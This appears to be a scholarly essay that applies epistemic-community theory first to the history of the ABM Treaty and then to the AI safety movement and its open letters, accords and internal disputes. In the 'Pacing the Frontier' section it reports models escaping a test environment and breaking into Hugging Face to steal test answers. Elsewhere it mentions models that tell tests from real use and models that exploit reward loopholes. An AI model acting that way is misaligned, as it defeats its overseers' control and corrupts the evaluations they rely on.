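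Military and national interests may partly explain American support for limiting missile defences. The Army ran the American ABM programme, so a theory that favoured offensive missiles over interceptors suited the Air Force, which paid for most of RAND's work. The United States also had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union for most of the 1960s, and a ban on defences would have kept them effective. But the physicists on the president's committee did not depend on the Air Force in the same way. The United States was also ahead in the radars and computers that missile defence required, so building defences could have served its interests just as well. Officials needed some theory of deterrence to decide which advantage mattered more, much as Haas would have expected.

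### Were Soviet leaders persuaded?

American experts spent more than a decade putting their ideas to Soviet counterparts. At talks in Geneva in 1958 on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates often said they expected to convince the other side by logical argument, but they did not succeed. Scientists from both countries kept meeting at the Pugwash conferences, private gatherings on nuclear dangers that began in 1957. From 1964 they also met in a smaller Soviet-American study group. At a Pugwash meeting in India that year, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, but their Soviet colleagues were sceptical.

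McNamara made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. By McNamara's account, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. A month later Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in favour of a joint halt to missile defences and asked to discuss the subject in the press, but the leadership refused.

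When formal negotiations opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, said that his side had once regarded missile defences as humane but had since realised that they could stimulate the arms race and cast doubt on a country's ability to retaliate. His argument was very close to the American theory, which is good evidence that the idea had reached Moscow.

It is weaker evidence that the idea made Soviet leaders want a treaty. Between Glassboro and Helsinki, the United States had decided to deploy interceptors and had begun testing missiles with several warheads, which could overwhelm the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Soviet engineers were already having trouble with that system. If Soviet leaders expected to lose the arms race, they had good reason to want a treaty, whatever they thought about stability.

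The American theory had two parts, and Soviet leaders may have believed only one of them. They plainly came to believe that an American shield would threaten their ability to retaliate. They could agree to the treaty without believing that their own shield would also make them less safe, because the one they had was poor and they lost little by not expanding it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989, so the military, at least, may not have been deeply convinced by the theory.

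The scientists may still have mattered a good deal. Few people outside the leadership had any say in Soviet security policy, but those few could be very effective, because the leadership faced little organised opposition once it had made up its mind. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet side of the study group, was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Men like him could explain to officials why the Americans wanted to limit defences and tell them that the offer was probably not a trick.

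The political scientist Steve Weber offered a structural explanation that does not depend on experts teaching governments. He argued that nuclear weapons had made the superpowers joint custodians of the international system, which gave them a reason to cooperate. But both superpowers already had large arsenals when Kosygin rejected McNamara's argument, so the weapons alone cannot explain why Moscow changed its position within two and a half years. The American deployment decision explains the timing better. The experts mainly contributed a form of agreement that both governments could defend at home.

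This also helps explain how a national network had an international effect. Adler stresses that the experts developed their theory inside the United States and that the government then adopted it as the basis for negotiation. After that, Soviet officials had to respond to it whether or not they had ever met an American strategist. The ozone scientists gained influence abroad in much the same way, by first persuading the United States.

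### The treaty and its end

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Its main limits were:

- Neither country could build a defence of its whole territory.
- Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A protocol of 1974 reduced this to one site.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
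- Each would check the other's compliance with satellites and other technical means, and neither would interfere with them.

The experts' theory explains most of this. Two hundred interceptors could not stop a retaliatory strike from a country with more than 1,000 land-based missiles, and under the theory, defending silos is desirable. The theory does not justify a site around a capital city, which the negotiators allowed because the Soviet Union had already built one.

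The treaty did less to limit the rest of the arms race than its supporters had hoped. They expected that if neither side had defences to overcome, neither would need a larger offensive force. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not stop either country from putting more warheads on each missile, and both added thousands.

Adler and Haas expected experts' influence to last through the institutions those experts had helped create, and for a while it did. In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles, and two years later his administration said the treaty allowed tests in space. Senators who disagreed could point to the text they had ratified, and the administration kept its tests within the stricter reading of the treaty.

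The treaty also let either country leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had only a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the State Department had absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Bush could leave the treaty without rejecting the old theory, which concerned two large arsenals. In January 2025, however, President Trump ordered plans for defenses against attacks by major powers as well. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

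The idea lasted thirty years, which is a long time in politics, so the withdrawal does not refute the claim about institutions. It does show that the claim depends on continued support from states. Adler and Haas had written that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts helped create. When the United States stopped doing so, nothing else kept the treaty in force.

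### Lessons for military AI

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) used the history of nuclear weapons to ask whether states could limit military AI. He argued that international norms can slow the spread of weapons, and that organised epistemic communities can "effectively catalyze arms control". He was less hopeful about promises to keep humans in control, because complex systems produce accidents that their operators cannot foresee.

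The word "catalyze" suits the ABM case because experts made an agreement easier to reach but did not give the Soviet Union its main reason for wanting one. But Maas's lesson applies only where experts are organised. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) reports scepticism that experts on military AI were coherent enough to repeat what the ABM network did.

Arms control campaigners and roboticists disagreed even about when weapons that choose their own targets would arrive. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the campaigners put them 20 to 30 years away, while the roboticists said "18 months, tops". Many researchers signed open letters, but Vignard (2018) argued in *Manifestos and open letters* that statements of alarm were not enough and that more scientists needed to take part in the UN talks on these weapons. The strategists of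 1960 had also disagreed with one another, but they had spent years on government panels and had a detailed theory of which weapons made war more likely.

Nuclear weapons were also easier to limit than AI is. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements. For example, under a later treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. AI has no equivalent test that experts generally accept, and private companies lead its development. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help invent such tests, and they suspect it may be too early for a treaty. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University, published a more urgent argument that willing states should form a coalition now, before their armed forces become too dependent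 on autonomous weapons to limit them.

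## AI safety researchers as an epistemic community

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, organisations and advocates working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Its ideas go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning this warning into a technical agenda. That agenda included stopping systems from exploiting loopholes in their reward schemes and finding ways for people to supervise work too complex for them to check. Members of the movement now work in universities, charities, government institutes and the companies that build the most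 capable AI.

The AI safety movement is an awkward case for Haas because many of the people who warn about AI work for the firms that develop it, whereas Rowland and Molina did not work for DuPont.

### The movement as an ethnographer saw it

The best-known study of the AI safety movement as an epistemic community is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes stricter research standards, describes the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the movement large sums. She had known its members as a tight-knit group on the edge of the AI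 world and wanted to see what effect the money would have. Bankman-Fried's exchange then went bankrupt, but the movement kept growing.

The study traces three ideas. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Existential risk is the danger of an event that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI safety grew partly out of these two ideas, as people who cared about them came to see AI as one of the largest risks. Ahmed and colleagues then studied four channels that spread the ideas and keep the community together:

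- online community-building, through web forums and career advice that bring in newcomers
- forecasting, in which people estimate when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do
- research papers, which turn moral concerns into technical problems
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the organisers have chosen

Ahmed and colleagues were mainly interested in "epistemic culture", a term from the sociology of science for the practices by which a field produces and checks its knowledge. Someone studying a culture asks how its members form their beliefs, whereas Haas wanted to know whether officials act on those beliefs. They also call the movement an epistemic community, but they define this as a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, which covers only two of Haas's four criteria. The study is good evidence that the movement is a community of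 some kind, but it doesn't establish that members agree about causes or policy.

### Values and causes

The movement comes closest to meeting Haas's first criterion, principled beliefs. Its members think preventing a catastrophe from AI is among the most important things anyone can do. But it is hard to say who its members are. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruist clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Some computer science professors used Bankman-Fried's money to get out of teaching for a semester and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Haas wanted researchers to list a community's members, and it isn't obvious whether these people belong on the list. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thinks a precise definition is impossible.

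Causal beliefs are a bigger problem. Members agree that people could lose control of advanced AI, but not on how likely this is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, writes that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. This matters for policy because someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent might be satisfied with better testing, while someone who puts it at 90 per cent will probably want development to stop.

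*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with 17 experts, likewise found the field more split on basic questions than outsiders might infer. Ahmed, by contrast, gave a talk in 2025 on the movement's "epistemic monoculture", according to Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). Both could be right, because the interviewer asked the experts for their own views and told them not to defer to others. If members normally defer a good deal, an observer on the forums would see more agreement than an interviewer would.

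The ozone scientists also disagreed about a lot, but it was enough that they shared a narrow belief that chlorine would keep building up. The closest equivalent in AI safety is probably the belief that nobody can yet verify how a very capable system will behave when it matters. A Google DeepMind researcher made nearly the same point when signing an open letter in July 2026. Most of the movement could accept it, and it supports a general case for caution. But the EPA could turn the belief about chlorine into a target for cutting emissions, and AI safety researchers have no comparable number.

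### Standards of proof

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws on Ahmed's study to argue that the movement relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code under which researchers would document their work, share it publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break it. A field with settled notions of validity would have little need for such a code. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

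The field does have recognisable methods. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, examines how researchers use stress tests, small-scale models of a danger and "existence proofs" to make speculative risks observable. An existence proof shows that a system can behave dangerously, but not how often it will in ordinary use. Tests of finished systems are also limited, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Researchers in the movement therefore share tests but disagree about how much the results prove.

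The sociologists see the movement as a "space between fields" rather than an immature discipline. Universities, firms, non-profits and governments exchange people and money in this space, and the sociologists think its ambiguities are useful. This account fits the movement's membership better than Haas's frame does, but it explains less about why a government would take the movement's advice.

### Agreement without a policy

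The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a useful test of the fourth criterion, a common policy enterprise. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote this edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This is close to uncertainty in Haas's sense. But the writers make no policy recommendations and state that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular approach.

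The report's contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology. Both can advise on a summary of the evidence, but they would be unlikely to agree on what governments should do about it. The report supplies consensual knowledge without a policy enterprise, and its contributors look more like a profession on Haas's grid than an epistemic community.

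Haas worried that governments had kept control of the IPCC's scientists. That concern applies less here, because government nominees gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the text.

Researchers have agreed on somewhat more in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out the safety research they consider most important. They also write that researchers had for years predicted some recent incidents and known how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them. A shared research agenda is a common project, but a modest one, because companies could fund all of it without slowing down.

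The AI safety movement as a whole meets the first criterion and only partly meets the others. Smaller groups within it meet the criteria more fully. Those who think catastrophe is very likely and want to halt AI development have a causal account and a matching policy, as do those who favour testing and gradual regulation. These groups resemble the factions that Adler found among the nuclear strategists.

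### The rival account from AI ethics

AI ethics researchers, another group of experts, study present harms such as discrimination. They trace these harms to the institutions and historical inequalities behind a system, whereas safety researchers more often blame a badly specified objective. Many ethics researchers also think that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is already hurting.

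Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 per cent of collaborations were within one camp, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both camps. The sample excludes preprints, where much safety research appears, so it represents academic AI better than it represents the AI safety movement.

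The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the two groups had similar goals but lacked access to each other's knowledge and people. One complained that "the safety groups have money and presence". Others see a deeper conflict. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which cites Ahmed's account of the epistemic community, argues that the movement's focus on catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks AI companies publish, and that as a result those frameworks do not require companies to act on anti-Black harms.

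The rivalry also makes influence harder to detect, because both camps use the word "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, whose definition of safe AI included not discriminating, with a Californian bill that concentrated on mass casualties and major financial damage. An official who promises "AI safety" may therefore have been influenced by either camp or by neither.

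### Belfield's two explanations

In May 2024 Ahmed called the AI safety movement's influence on media and policy "extraordinarily effective". The same month, Frazier wrote that its early efforts had failed, since an open letter demanding a moratorium had done nothing to slow AI down. They were measuring different things, because the movement had changed what officials discussed but not much of what companies did.

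Belfield had tried to explain such results in his 2020 paper, which he wrote at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. His "AI community" was wider than the AI safety movement and took in engineers, students, campaigners and people working on bias. He borrowed from Cross five conditions under which experts are more likely to persuade:

| Condition | Belfield's verdict in 2020 | What he expected |
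|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met | Less novelty, but continued complexity |
| Experts have access to decision makers and understand them | Met in both companies and governments | Continued access |
| The field has respected data and technical systems, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions | Met, for example by data on bias and error rates | Better data, though none yet on the human cost of autonomous weapons |
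| Experts get involved early or at a technical stage | Met | Terms of debate that become harder to change |
| Experts are credible and more cohesive than their rivals | Largely met | Unclear, especially on military work |

He concluded that the "window of influence may be shrinking" but was unlikely to close. The scores are his own judgements, and the third seems too high for the AI safety movement, because nobody has data on how often AI causes human extinction, whereas researchers can count how often a system misidentifies faces.

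Belfield's second explanation is that AI companies' staff could bargain because their skills were scarce and they were hard to replace, which did not depend on persuading officials. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Defense Department, and two months later Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield thought a growing supply of graduates might weaken the staff's bargaining power, and that non-disclosure agreements and the lack of unions already limited it.

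Bargaining power explains the Maven case better than expertise does. Google's managers already knew what the contract was for, but they needed to keep their engineers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that in early 2026 staff at the two companies protested when the US government pressed AI firms to relax their limits on military use. These workers were in a weaker position, because a threat to quit has much less force against a government that can turn to a rival firm than against an employer.

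### Kalish and the rivalry with China

In *Existential Risk*, a William & Mary thesis, Kalish (2025) asks why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He finds that it had many attributes of an epistemic community but that great-power competition overrode it. In the United States, the Biden administration was receptive at first, before deregulatory pressure and strategic concerns took over. Chinese leaders supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts a place in official institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

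This is plausible, but the study's design makes it hard to prove. Both countries were in the same rivalry and both disappointed the experts, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without the rivalry. Although rivalry can block an agreement, it can also give each side a reason to want one. Washington and Moscow were rivals when they signed the ABM Treaty.

Events after the period Kalish studied also complicate his account. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. The administration later forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and delayed an OpenAI release. A government that cared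 only about staying ahead of China would have been slow to restrict its own leading companies. But officials acted on security grounds, using export controls, so Kalish could reply that national security was still the deciding factor.

The window that Belfield expected to shrink had opened wider, for a reason he had anticipated: new capabilities kept creating new policy problems.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

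On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They feared that AI systems would soon do most of the work of building their successors, faster than people could understand or control.

Haas's method begins by identifying a community's members and what they believed beforehand. The open letter's signers included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an early count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The differences suggest that beliefs mattered, because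 the companies face similar competition and Anthropic has the closest ties to the AI safety movement. Anthropic's staff also had the least to fear from signing, because their chief executive had signed.

The timing suggests a shock of the kind Haas described. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the incident had alarmed people inside and outside the companies. The signers knew more than most officials about how quickly such systems were improving, so their expertise explains much of their concern.

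Company interest explains more of what the signers requested. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language. A firm that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but a rule that binds every firm puts it at much less of a disadvantage. DuPont was in a similar position in 1986. Rivalry between states affected the wording in a similar way. The signers asked for an international effort and noted that countries were also under pressure not to slow down alone.

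Soares thought the letter understated the danger, and objected to its opening claim that AI could create a better future. Mowshowitz replied, in effect, that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. The employees' bargaining power seems to have mattered little, because they were not making demands of their bosses, some of whom had also signed.

### The White House accord

Two months later, on 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to guard against unintended access to systems, and that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a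 ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

The accord mainly covers how each company manages itself rather than the tools the July signers had requested, which suggests that they did not persuade the government. Much of this was already familiar to the industry, since Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025. Similarly, each side in the ozone negotiations proposed the controls it had already adopted.

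Company interest therefore explains the accord best, and the support for data centres fits both that interest and the race with China. Safety experts probably contributed indirectly. They had spent years developing tests and risk thresholds inside the companies, so the government had existing practices to copy when it wanted commitments. Haas would call this institutionalization, though he expected it to happen mainly in public agencies. A company can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a government can leave a treaty.

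### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

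The dispute makes it hard to treat the movement as a single epistemic community. A little under half of the early signatures on the July letter had come from Anthropic, and now another part of the movement was attacking the company. Both sides say that self-improving AI is dangerous, but they disagree about whether a company worried about the danger makes the world safer by staying at the frontier. That depends partly on how its rivals would behave if it dropped out, which research on AI models can't settle.

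Shared expertise does not explain who signed either. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and so share neither the movement's causal beliefs nor its policy aims. They fit Sebenius's idea of a coalition better than Haas's idea of a community, because people can oppose the same company for incompatible reasons. Employment and state rivalry explain little. Commercial interest may have affected the timing, since Anthropic was preparing to go public, but it does not explain why safety researchers signed. Their objection was about strategy, and Belfield was right to doubt that the AI community would stay cohesive.
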